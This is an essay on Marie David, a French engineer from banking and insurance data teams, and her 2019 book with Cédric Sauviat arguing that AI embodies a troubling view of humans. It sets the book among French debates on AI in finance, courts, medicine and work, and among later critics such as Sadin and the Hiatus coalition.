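# Marie David, French engineer and co-author of "Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie"

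## Her training and work in data before 2019

Marie David is a French engineer who led data and artificial intelligence teams in banking and insurance. She is best known for *Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism"), which she published in 2019 with fellow engineer Cédric Sauviat. They argue that AI carries a troubling view of human beings and that a society can refuse it.

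The little information available about her working life comes from the publisher's note to Sauviat and David's *La nouvelle barbarie*. According to the publisher, she has an engineering degree from the École polytechnique and has led several teams working on big data and AI in banks and insurers. The publisher does not name her employers or posts, or give her year of graduation. No interview has been found in which she explains why she began to write about AI.

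The École polytechnique, founded in 1794, is the best known of the French engineering schools. It is one of the *grandes écoles*, selective institutions separate from the universities, and most of its French students enter by competitive examination after two or three years of preparatory classes that emphasize mathematics and physics. The armed forces ministry oversees it. The school long supplied the state with officers and engineers. Some graduates still join the technical corps of the civil service, but many go into industry, consulting, research or finance.

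Insurers had an obvious use for people with that much mathematics. AXA (2017), the French insurance group, created a chair at the school in data science for insurance, partly to attract data specialists to the business. The podcast *Luc Barnaud, Group Chief Data and IA Officer* features a graduate whose career resembles David's in outline. Barnaud began in consulting, then ran data at the insurer BNP Paribas Cardif and, from 2018, at the banking group BPCE. His career shows that David's path was not eccentric, though one example can't establish what graduates usually do.

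### Data teams in French banks and insurers

"Big data" means collecting and analyzing data sets too large for older tools, and companies commonly used the term for this work in the 2010s. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Companies used the two together because machine learning needed many examples and they had years of customer records.

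Several people close to this work described it in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2018), an issue of Annales des Mines, a journal edited at the French economy ministry. Yves Caseau, head of information systems at the tyre maker Michelin, explained that a team usually starts by collecting and cleaning the data. It then picks methods to try, connects them to the firm's existing software, and spends a long time tuning and checking the results. Caseau warned in particular about spurious correlations, which are meaningless links in the data, and overfitting, where a model matches the old cases so closely that it does badly on new ones.

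A "big data and AI" team in those years probably spent more time on records and statistics than on anything a customer would have recognised as artificial intelligence. Olivier Fliche, who supervised commercial practices at the ACPR, the French authority for banks and insurers, wrote in Annales des Mines that AI in both sectors was still at a very early stage. Financial firms answering a European consultation had reported very few AI tools. They expected AI to become an extra layer on top of big data, useful for sorting large volumes of text and improving predictions. Projects on complaints, insurance claims and fraud were only starting.

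Automated help with customers' messages was one of the more advanced uses, and Crédit Mutuel, a cooperative bank that also sells insurance, gives the fullest account of it. Its advisers received more than 300,000 e-mails a day. In 2015 the bank agreed with IBM to work on a French version of Watson, IBM's system for processing ordinary language, and in the first half of 2017 it installed the first tools in 2,800 branches. Frantz Rublé, the bank's deputy chief executive, described the e-mail analyser in Annales des Mines. The program matched each message against a list of frequent requests, such as booking an appointment, making a transfer or blocking a card, and flagged urgent ones. It then gave the adviser a link to the right application, sometimes with fields already filled in, and a draft reply. The adviser alone decided what to send and whether to approve an operation.

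To prepare the system, bank staff labelled 10,000 anonymised e-mails by request and urgency, and the project team built a dictionary of about a thousand concepts. Rublé reasoned that each of the bank's 20,000 advisers had a personal idea of what "urgent" meant, so the bank chose not to let the system learn directly from them. Experts reviewed their feedback before anyone changed the tool.

Rublé's figures come from the bank that paid for the project, but he was candid about its limits. When two of the bank's experts read the same message under the same conditions as the program, they interpreted it differently in one case out of five, and Rublé took that as a ceiling on what software could achieve. A second set of tools, virtual assistants that advisers used to search the bank's 52,000 internal documents, gave a satisfactory answer about two times in three. He would have preferred to drop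 the term "artificial intelligence" because it caused needless worry and inflated hopes. In his view, the machine reproduced a set of examples and understood nothing. David and Sauviat's book, by contrast, treats the supposed likeness of human and machine as part of AI itself.

Insurers also wanted data to help them set prices. In *Intelligence artificielle et assurance*, Dixneuf (2018), then chief executive of Aviva France, wrote that data now allowed insurers to assess risk customer by customer. He also saw that finer prices could destroy the pooling on which insurance depends. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an insurer's drivers cost it €200 a year in claims and the other half €600. A common premium of €400 covers all the claims. Once an insurer can tell the two groups apart, it can offer the first group a premium of €200, and any competitor that still charges €400 will be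 left with the drivers who cost €600. Their premium then has to rise to €600, even if nobody has made a mistake or broken a rule. AXA presented pricing based on behaviour as a way to tailor products and do more to prevent accidents, which is also true, at least for customers whose behaviour lowers their price.

Fliche looked at the same development from the customer's side. Insurers generally understand the risks they cover better than their customers do, and more data widens that gap. An insurer could, for instance, exclude the risks that it alone knows to be the most significant. If it also understood each customer's habits of judgement, it could more easily get them to accept a one-sided contract. Fliche thought existing European rules on customer protection were broadly adequate for the techniques of the day. He added that insurers who took such practices to the extreme would ruin the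 trust their business depends on.

In claims handling, Dixneuf noted, some insurance contracts were thirty or even fifty years old, and employees spent their days copying information from one ageing computer system to another. Software that could read incoming documents, including handwritten ones, and do the copying was a real saving. Fraud detection was part of the same process. Usually, a program scores each new claim by comparing it with past claims that investigators found to be honest or false, and investigators look first at the claims with the highest scores. A high score is a reason to open a file but proves nothing about the claimant.

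### From a customer's data to a decision

Fraud scores and credit scores both come from scoring models, programs that turn facts about a person or a claim into a number used to make a decision. Lenders were using such models decades before big data became fashionable. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The example below uses invented numbers and does not describe any of David's projects.

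A customer asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank knows that repayments on her existing debts take 35 per cent of her income, that she has held her job for four years and that she missed one payment in the past year. The model combines these facts in a weighted sum:

z = −3.5 + (0.04 × 35) − (0.1 × 4) + (0.8 × 1) = −1.7

The weights come from old loans whose outcome the bank already knows. A program adjusts them until the probabilities it computes fit the record of repayments and defaults as closely as possible. Here debts and missed payments raise the sum, while years in a job lower it. A standard formula, the logistic function, then turns the sum into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

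p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.7) ≈ 0.15

So the model puts her risk of default at about 15 per cent. To get from there to a decision, the bank needs a threshold, and the threshold depends on money. Say the bank earns €900 if she repays and loses €6,000 if she defaults. It breaks even when

(1 − p) × 900 = p × 6,000

which gives p = 900 / 6,900, or about 13 per cent. Her 15 per cent lies above that line, and a bank that applied the rule mechanically would refuse her. If the model is accurate, about 85 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid. The refusal makes sense for the bank's accounts as a whole and is still wrong for most of the people who receive it.

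At this point, the bank might send every application between 10 and 20 per cent to a human adviser, who rings the customer and learns that the missed payment was a direct debit that failed while she was changing banks. Without that entry, the sum falls to −2.5 and the probability to less than 8 per cent, so the adviser overrules the refusal and grants the loan. But the adviser needs the time to ring and the authority to depart from the score. An applicant at 25 per cent with an equally good explanation would never get the call, because the bank wouldn't send her file to an adviser.

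European law gave this human step some weight. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with certain exceptions. The word "solely" matters because an adviser is clearly part of the decision when they look into a case, but adds very little to it if they confirm whatever figure appears on the screen.

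Claire Castanet and Camille Planes, writing on finance in Annales des Mines, were worried about an earlier stage, when a learning system produces rules that rest on assumptions and then apply automatically to very large numbers of people. Unless a firm identifies and debates those assumptions, it risks discriminating by age, shutting out people on low incomes or charging unfair fees. They wanted firms to monitor such systems permanently and build in circuit breakers. They also asked whether a firm should interrupt the smooth sequence of screens that leads a customer to a purchase, since speed favours intuitive choices over informed consent.

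Dixneuf asked who would be at fault if a chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer with serious consequences: the manufacturer, the company that had supplied its knowledge, or even the chatbot itself. He had no answer yet, and expected insurers to find one only when they could quantify the risk and the courts had built up some case law. A year later, an issue of Annales des Mines (2019) on the digital economy of the financial sector included an article on contracts and liability for AI in finance.

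### The public setting in 2018

By then AI had become a matter of government policy. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to draw up a plan. Villani's team included a research director from Inria, the national institute for computer science, staff of the National Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Their report, Villani (2018), appeared in March 2018 and proposed a national AI strategy. In September 2019 the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, of which Villani was first vice-president, held a hearing with Bertrand Pailhès, the strategy's national coordinator (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

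Many of the engineers and executives around these projects acknowledged risks but wanted to go ahead. Jacques Serris, a senior state engineer who coordinated the 2018 issue of Annales des Mines, hoped to move away from talk that only spread anxiety about surveillance, lost competitiveness and the power of the large platforms. He wanted to preserve a positive image of AI, partly so that students would keep choosing demanding courses in mathematics, engineering and data science.

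Dixneuf accepted that many jobs would probably disappear, especially mid-level ones, and that some customers and employees found the pace of change dehumanising. His remedy was retraining and better management, with people at the centre of the relationship. He wrote that AI was already here and would become widespread, and that applying the precautionary principle systematically was a timid political response to progress that society was unlikely to reverse. The following year, David, who came from the same sector, co-wrote a book that denied AI was inevitable.

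## The 2019 book and its argument

*Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* is partly an introduction to AI and partly a case against it. According to the publisher's note, David and Sauviat, both engineers, explain how the various techniques developed and then examine how machines now challenge human beings. David came to the subject from data teams in finance. Sauviat ran a company and had campaigned for several years for a public debate on AI. The publisher does not separate their contributions, so this report attributes the argument to both.

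The publisher summarized the argument in a few sentences, in its own words and without the supporting reasoning. The summary starts with everyday technologies such as geolocation, automatic replies to e-mails and offers aimed at a shopper's tastes, which the digital giants say are for our own good. David and Sauviat reply that AI is unlike other technologies because it contains a philosophy, a troubling view of life and of human beings.

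### A philosophy inside a technology

The history of the field gives this claim some support. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funds for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they newly called "artificial intelligence". They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Their research plan therefore included a view about minds, whereas building a railway required no comparable view about human beings.

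But much of what firms call AI does not have these origins. Statisticians were using the formula behind a bank's credit score long before anyone marketed it as artificial intelligence. Either they were already practising the philosophy without realising it, or the philosophy comes from how the formula is named and marketed rather than from the calculation.

The French philosopher Alombert, in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, leans towards the second explanation. She thinks that phrases such as "machine learning" and "conversational agent" imply that devices have human mental abilities. She borrows the point from Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. Simondon criticised a "mythical representation of the robot", in which people imagine machines as doubles of themselves, with a soul and a separate existence. Canguilhem complained in a 1980 lecture that advertisers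 had turned scientists' useful models of the brain into commonplaces. He thought talk of artificial brains helped to hide decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

Alombert shares many of David and Sauviat's worries, but she concludes that the dangers come less from digital technology than from the near-monopolies that control it, and from political choices and business models that could be different. Her counterexample is Wikipedia, which also uses algorithms but whose contributors write, dispute and correct the articles under public rules. David and Sauviat need a stronger claim, because if AI could be harmless under other owners, there would be good reason to reform the industry but much less reason to refuse the technology.

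They could find some support in Alombert's own essay, though. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the anthropologist Jack Goody, she treats writing as a tool that changed how people think, whatever its owners intended. Her account supports a claim that is weaker than the publisher's but easier to defend, that a technology can shape minds without containing a doctrine about them.

### Human-machine equivalence

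The alleged philosophy is human-machine equivalence, the idea that a human being and a machine are the same kind of thing. Using a machine does not commit anyone to this idea. Frantz Rublé put IBM's language software into Crédit Mutuel's branches while insisting that the software understood nothing. A bank that replaces an adviser's judgement with a score has accepted only that the two are interchangeable for that decision, at that cost.

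In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing made the classic case for judging machines by their performance. He found the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed asking instead how well a machine could do at a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a machine might produce the right words and feel nothing, and replied that nobody can inspect another person's experience either. People accept that others have minds because of what they say and do, and he saw no reason to apply a harsher standard to machines.

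Turing also allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but differed greatly from what a person does. So even he had to show only that a difference in kind between people and machines doesn't settle whether machines can think, not that they are the same kind of thing.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle attacked the idea that the right program is enough for a mind. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and a stock of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rules and passes back the characters they prescribe. With a good enough rulebook, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does, and concluded that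 running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

Searle's critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any character meant. The dispute remains open, and many philosophers find Searle's answer too quick, since a program running in the man's head might support an understanding that the man lacks.

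Searle's position only partly supports David and Sauviat's. He agreed that human beings are biological machines and held that brains think because of their physical processes, but he rejected the idea that a program could do the same on any hardware. The publisher's word "equivalence" covers both the claim that people are machines and the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and a person can accept one without the other.

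Some writers come closer to promoting equivalence than any bank does. In June 2025 the sociologist Franck Cochoy published an article in the online review AOC whose title called for "anti-Luddism" and a good welcome for AI among humans. Bonanni (2025) replied in an open letter, *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* ("Are human beings machines like any others?"). He described Cochoy's theme as people's refusal to credit AI with intelligence, and accused social scientists of doing the industry's marketing for it. The exchange supports David and Sauviat in that the idea they attacked has educated defenders in France, but it doesn't show that the idea came from the technology.

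### Thought without a subject

Equivalence, the publisher continues, makes it possible to imagine "a thought without a subject", which denies subjectivity. This means thinking that nobody experiences. It would have been a contradiction for Descartes, who could doubt everything except that he, the doubter, existed. But in the eighteenth century the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg questioned the inference from thinking to a thinker, suggesting that one should say "it thinks", as German speakers say "it flashes" of lightning. So people could imagine thought without a subject well before computers. AI has added apparent examples, such as a letter that answers a complaint point by point although perhaps nobody meant what it says.

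Whether these are real examples depends on the argument between Turing and Searle. On Searle's view, the machine that wrote the letter does not think, so it produced text without a subject, but no thought. If the machine has experiences, there is a subject. The publisher's phrase fits only if a system can think without experiencing anything. That view is respectable, and common among people who define intelligence as the ability to reach goals or solve problems.

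Even then, denying subjectivity requires another premise. If a program with no inner life read X-rays as well as a radiologist, this would show that the task does not require an inner life, but not that the radiologist lacks one or that hers has no value. The worry is stronger as a claim about institutions. A hospital or court that evaluates work only by its output ignores what the doctor notices or the judge feels bound by, and a customer whom a bank refuses by formula may never find a person who made the decision. Canguilhem saw the same danger, but he thought that the machine merely hid the people who still made the decisions.

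The charge that AI denies subjectivity may also be the best clue to the book's title, because the publisher never explains "barbarism". The philosopher Michel Henry had used the word in *La Barbarie* (1987) for a culture that accepts scientific objectivity as the only truth and leaves out life as each person feels it. His meaning would suit the book, but there is no evidence that David and Sauviat took the word from him, and they may have chosen it simply because it made a strong title. Sadin (2018) had already made a similar charge in *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, which promised the anatomy of a "radical antihumanism".

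### Justice, medicine and work

The argument then moves from ideas to institutions. In the book's account, AI imitates people and thereby challenges them in essential parts of social life. The publisher names justice, medicine and the organisation of work, and adds that the machine sometimes surpasses people. Machines now outperform people at far more tasks than they did in 2019, but this does not refute David and Sauviat, because their objection was to the challenge itself and did not depend on machines failing.

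In the year the book came out, the French parliament banned reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban is in Article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019 on the reform of the courts, and offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The state was opening court decisions to the public, and with enough of them a firm could calculate how often a given judge rejected a given kind of claim. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban two days before the law was promulgated. It accepted that such profiles could expose judges to pressure and lead litigants to shop for a favourable court.

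The law is narrower than its reputation suggests, since a company may still predict the likely outcome of a type of case, or the usual compensation in a type of dispute, if it does not profile the judge by name. The ban also stops researchers from checking whether one named judge treats similar people differently from another. Legislators protected magistrates from statistical scrutiny but did not settle how far magistrates themselves should rely on statistics. France's 1978 data protection law comes closer to David and Sauviat's concern, because it already barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality.

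Medicine offers a more direct test, because researchers can measure what happens to a doctor's skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Afterwards the centres used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

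Before they began using the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one additional patient in every seventeen. The doctors were specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had used the AI for at most three months.

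The study did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so other causes are possible. One is a heavier workload, which may make doctors look less carefully. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the study's first period and 1,382 in its second, including 734 with AI. The detection rate in those 734 was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier figure. If losing the habit of looking were the only cause, one would expect the rate with AI to have fallen less. Randomised trials elsewhere have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without. A hospital might therefore benefit from the tool on most days and notice the lost skill only when the tool is unavailable.

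Work was the third field the publisher named, and later critics have shifted the discussion there away from robots replacing people. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, Jarrige (2025) reviewed *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism"), a book by the labour sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell. Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, splits a job into small tasks whose content and pace managers decide. Jarrige reports that AI carries this division further, so that employees stay but their jobs become narrower. This could happen even with good intentions. For example, an adviser who starts each day from the draft replies written by Crédit Mutuel's e-mail tool has less to work out.

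Carbonell's analysis fits the publisher's sentence about the organisation of work, but it doesn't depend on the philosophy. For a century, managers split up jobs to reduce costs and increase control, without believing that workers and machines were the same kind of thing.

### Passivity, democracy and the GAFA

The publisher then lists three possible consequences: human beings become passive, human relations are destroyed, and democracy is undermined at its foundations. The publisher uses the verb "risks" for all three, so the passage warns of these harms rather than predicting them. This also makes it hard to refute, since a danger can be real even if the harm never happens.

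The Polish figures support the book's argument about passivity, with the reservations above. Alombert illustrates the same mechanism with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for forgetfulness, and the king answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memory. She thinks chatbots extend the loss from memory to expression, because a person who asks for a finished text no longer has to recall, imagine a reader or find the words. She also accepts that writing was a remedy as well as a poison, and that few people would now give it up.

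The fear for human relations has also persisted. In a new book discussed in La Vie des idées (2026), an online review, the sociologist Dominique Boullier argues that social networks and AI threaten to "dehumanise" individuals and groups. Boullier had meant only to update a textbook from 2019, but Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the arrival of ChatGPT led him to write a more alarmed book. His change of plan shows that one specialist has grown more worried since David and Sauviat's book, but it is weak evidence that human relations have deteriorated.

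Alombert's argument about democracy again starts from Plato, who criticised the sophists for reciting speeches they had not understood, arguing either side and selling their words like goods. She thinks generated text resembles their speeches because it reads well, but nobody has interpreted, checked or debated anything to produce it. People who make disinformation can fill fake accounts with it. The recommendation systems of commercial social networks then amplify whatever is most popular, sensational or shocking, because that keeps users connected.

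Alombert also fears that readers will have to doubt every text once they know that any of them may come from a machine and that they cannot tell which ones do. This comes close to the publisher's phrase about the foundations of democracy, since citizens who believe nothing they read have no shared facts to argue from.

She thinks the danger of manipulation is far greater now than in Plato's day. She argues from what the tools make possible, which leaves open how large the effect is. AI makes lies easier to produce, but a lie still has to reach people and convince them, and wary readers are harder to convince. Part of the danger also has little to do with generated text. Social networks promote shocking posts because they sell attention, and a legislature could regulate this without refusing AI.

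The publisher's last charge is that the new services, though sometimes useful and certainly efficient, mainly enrich the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon). That list is now out of date. It omits OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in 2022, Microsoft, its early backer, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. The French company Mistral, founded in 2023, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released capable models that anyone can download. Without paying Google, a bank can now run one on its own machines, adapt it to its own documents and keep its customers' data in-house.

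But free models do not end the concentration. A firm without its own hardware has to rent it, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a company that gives a model away can withhold the next version. David and Sauviat were partly wrong about which companies would win, but they were right to expect a few very large ones to take much of the gain. Alombert would add that this is a matter of ownership, which governments can change.

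### Whether a society can refuse

The book concludes that AI is neither progress like any other nor an irrevocable direction of history. Jarrige likewise denies that AI is a fate people must accept without criticism, and calls for renewed forms of resistance. Both positions are logically sound, since a country doesn't have to use a technology everywhere just because it exists or is profitable. In the French rules on courts, for example, the legislature rejected particular uses.

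A single firm is in a much weaker position, because an insurer that gives up individual pricing alone loses the customers who are cheapest to insure to its rivals. Refusing to price individually works only if every insurer has to do it. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums from December 2012, although the statistical difference in their claims was real. Since every insurer had to ignore the difference, none could win customers by using it. Insurers could still look for other data that partly tracked the same difference.

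That case concerned one variable in one industry, and the court had authority over the whole market. Refusing AI in general would require deciding which systems, from credit formulas to chatbots, count as AI, and getting rival states to agree. Downloadable models weaken the charge against the GAFA, but they also make refusal harder, because no government can recall a file that people have already copied.

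## Her public role and the French critics of AI since 2019

Marie David has made no known public statements on AI outside the 2019 book, whether in interviews, talks, opinion pieces or later publications. Her name is common in France, so an article signed "Marie David" can count as hers only if it mentions the book or her work in banking and insurance.

David may have left the public role to her co-author, Cédric Sauviat. The publisher's note to their book mentions his campaign for a public debate on AI and his regular media appearances on the subject, but attributes neither activity to her. Publishers like to advertise authors whom journalists already know, so she probably had no such profile in 2019. The note doesn't show whether she has gained one since.

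It is unconfirmed whether Sauviat founded the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle ("French association against artificial intelligence"), what the group asked for, and whether David belonged to it. The publisher mentions only the campaign for a debate, a milder demand than the association's name implies.

In March 2017, the French Parliament's office for science and technology unanimously adopted *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the deputy de Ganay and the senator Gillot. They blamed "alarmist visions" for much of the public's reluctance about AI and called the prospect of superintelligence in the short or medium term "just a fantasy". They accepted that AI carried risks and wanted a national institute to lead a discussion of ethical principles, but not of whether France should have AI at all. They also proposed public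 information campaigns and exhibitions to promote the technology.

### How much room critics had

Newspapers also gave critics little space. For *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis gathered 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook, all from 2012 to 2022. A program grouped passages in which the same words tended to occur together. Tsimpoukis treated each group as a frame, or way of presenting AI, and read individual passages to see what the group was about. He also mapped which people and organisations the newspapers mentioned together, and which users of X retweeted one another.

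Four main clusters of names dominated press coverage from 2016 to 2019: big technology companies, politicians and EU institutions, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. The only exception was a small cluster made up of the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups accounted for 22.55 per cent of the text, and the world economy and the technology giants for another 18 per cent. On X, 37.47 per cent of the users who posted about AI mostly interacted with accounts covering technology and business news. One tweet that Tsimpoukis quotes advertised nine uses of data science in banking, David's own trade, from modelling risk to personalised marketing.

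These figures probably overstate the imbalance. Half of the articles came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, and only 268 from *L'Humanité*. Counting names also doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, because an article attacking Google still mentions it.

Press coverage changed once critics had a specific use of AI to object to. The city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, and opposition councillors complained that citizens had no control over it. From 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* wrote more about facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about economics and innovation. Journalists had made room for critics of a particular camera system, which a council or a court could stop, but David and Sauviat objected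 to the whole view of human beings behind AI, which no council can vote on.

Far-right users and conspiracy theorists also took up their theme on X. Among users who posted about AI there from 2020 to 2022, Tsimpoukis found a cluster of technology critics and left-leaning users that made up 1.71 per cent of the total, and a cluster of far-right users and people spreading misinformation or conspiracy theories that made up 4.36 per cent. The second cluster was especially likely to post about the relationship between humans and machines, and about software replacing doctors. Nothing links David or Sauviat to these users, but anyone who warned on X in 2021 that AI threatened what is human risked sounding like people who believed that vaccines altered DNA.

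### Whether "AI" names one thing

David and Sauviat's book appeared in the same year as another French book that tried to correct the public's picture of AI by explaining it. *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"), which Luc Julia wrote with the novelist Ondine Khayat (Julia, 2019), addressed readers who feared that robots would take over the world. Julia traced the confusion to "an immense misunderstanding" at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Interstices, an online review of computing research, introduces him as scientific director at Renault and a specialist in self-driving cars. It summarises his point that today's AI is a powerful tool, but very different from the one in science fiction.

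Both books start from the comparison of machines with people. Julia considers the comparison a mistake about the technology and thinks fear should fade when people stop making it, while David and Sauviat treat it as part of the technology itself. Julia's view fits a credit score better, but correcting the technology's name doesn't help a customer whom the bank refuses. A tool can do great harm without being intelligent, so Julia answers the fear of robots but not most of David and Sauviat's worries about courts, hospitals and offices.

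Another group of critics focused on what AI consumes and whom it serves, rather than on what it is. Hiatus is a coalition of more than twenty French organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It presented itself in a Le Monde opinion piece, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), four days before France hosted an international AI summit. Its founding manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), objects to the raw materials, water and energy that chips and data centres require. It also condemns the exploitation of the workers who build and maintain the systems, especially in poorer countries. Tsimpoukis had found that the French media up to 2022 did not frame AI in terms of its environmental impact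 or the piecework behind it, so these complaints were fairly new to the national debate.

Other parts of the manifesto are closer to the 2019 book. The signatories think AI takes skills away from workers, from farming to the arts, and strengthens managers' control. They expect major "anthropological" consequences if society delegates healthcare or education to it. They see the EU's AI Act, which its supporters present as effective regulation, as mainly a way to promote a market. They leave open whether certain applications might serve the general interest, and they ask for democratic control and a "drastic limitation" of uses. Cleaner electricity or better pay would not resolve David and Sauviat's objections. The coalition's case depends more on how firms and governments build and use the systems, so it is easier to turn into law, but a reformed industry could also answer it more easily.

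Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French internet engineer who usually agrees with these organisations, replied within days in *Faut-il critiquer l’IA ?* ("Should we criticise AI?") that they had blamed AI for too much (Bortzmeyer, 2025). He argued that harm to human rights comes from digital technology in general, and from technical innovation of every kind. Governments were running down public services in the name of online administration well before ChatGPT. His example is ANEF, the French online system for residence permits, whose failures the state's rights ombudsman had documented. He argued that critics repeat the story AI's promoters tell when they treat it as a sharp break with a more or less tolerable past. He considers "AI" mostly a marketing term without a precise definition. He accepts that language models exist and have improved greatly, but doubts that they fundamentally change the questions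 people were already asking.

He is a little unfair to Hiatus. The manifesto treats the promises made for AI as part of more than half a century of rhetoric about computers, so its signatories can hardly think the trouble began in 2022. They can also point out that the scale has changed, and that building more data centres uses more water and power whatever the programs they run are called.

The criticism has more force against David and Sauviat, because they explicitly deny that AI is a technology like any other. Bortzmeyer could fairly say that their book presents a set of complaints about the internet as complaints about AI. The publisher's first example of AI in daily life is geolocation, but a phone can find its position by timing satellite signals, without AI. The charges that new services make people passive and enrich the GAFA also apply to search engines, app stores and online shops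 in general.

The point about human-machine equivalence holds up better against Bortzmeyer's objection. An applicant locked out by ANEF may well feel that nobody is listening, but the online form does not make anyone wonder whether it can think, as a chatbot does. If David and Sauviat had limited the special status of AI to that point, their book would have been narrower, but it would have answered Bortzmeyer better.

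### The loss of language and judgement

Éric Sadin, the philosopher who accused AI of antihumanism a year before David and Sauviat's book, does believe in a sharp break. The publisher's summary of his 2018 book describes AI as a power that claims to assess reality more reliably than people can. According to the summary, once AI guides human affairs, it will destroy the free exercise of judgement and action, the principle on which law and politics rest. Sadin returned to the subject in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The desert of ourselves") (Sadin, 2025), where he shifted his main concern from judgement to language.

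In an interview with Libération (2025), he dated the break to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Machines had been taking over physical tasks for two centuries and some mental ones more recently, he said, but now they were taking over the ability to form thoughts and put them into words. He reported that teachers no longer understood their mission and that large numbers of pupils had given up writing.

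Sadin bases this partly on how the programs work. A language model, he said, picks the word that most often followed the previous one in past usage, so it tends to reproduce what people have already written. He said a human speaker links ideas in a personal way and does not know exactly what the next sentence will be. This oversimplifies the technique. A model calculates probabilities from all the text before it, not just the last word, and usually draws from several likely continuations. It can therefore produce sentences that nobody has written, and AI systems now find proofs that had escaped mathematicians. But his worry about schools doesn't depend on this claim, since even an original essay gives no practice to a pupil who did not write it.

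*Libération* presents Sadin's new book as a description of the damage and of the means people still have to regulate these systems. Sadin therefore shares David and Sauviat's charge that AI diminishes human beings, and like them he does not treat its advance as beyond control. David and Sauviat wrote when the everyday examples of AI were targeted offers and automatic replies, so their case did not depend on a talking machine. Sadin's 2025 argument is more vivid because everyone can now try one, but it relies more on claims about what such a machine can't do.

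Artists tied the loss of expression to economic concerns. In February 2025, several associations of authors, translators and designers backed a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde in Paris. Their statement, La Charte's *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025), joins the journalists' union SNJ in calling for a "humanist alternative" and opposes the plundering of creative works and insecure employment. These positions are compatible with what Julia says about misleading names.

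All these critics have some connection with *technocritique*, the French tradition that questions technical change itself as well as its misuse, but they don't form a school. In his review of Carbonell's book on work, Jarrige, a historian of the tradition, was surprised that Carbonell did not cite Sadin, who had been sounding the alarm for ten years. Carbonell wants workers to regain democratic control over production and ends with a call to revive Luddism, the movement of English machine-breakers in the early nineteenth century, while Sadin writes about what a person is. David and Sauviat are closer to Sadin than to Carbonell. The tradition also has political quarrels. Regnauld's *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons", 2026) devotes one of its three parts to "troubles" within the tradition and another to a critique that would be emancipatory.

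### Leaving the trade or changing it

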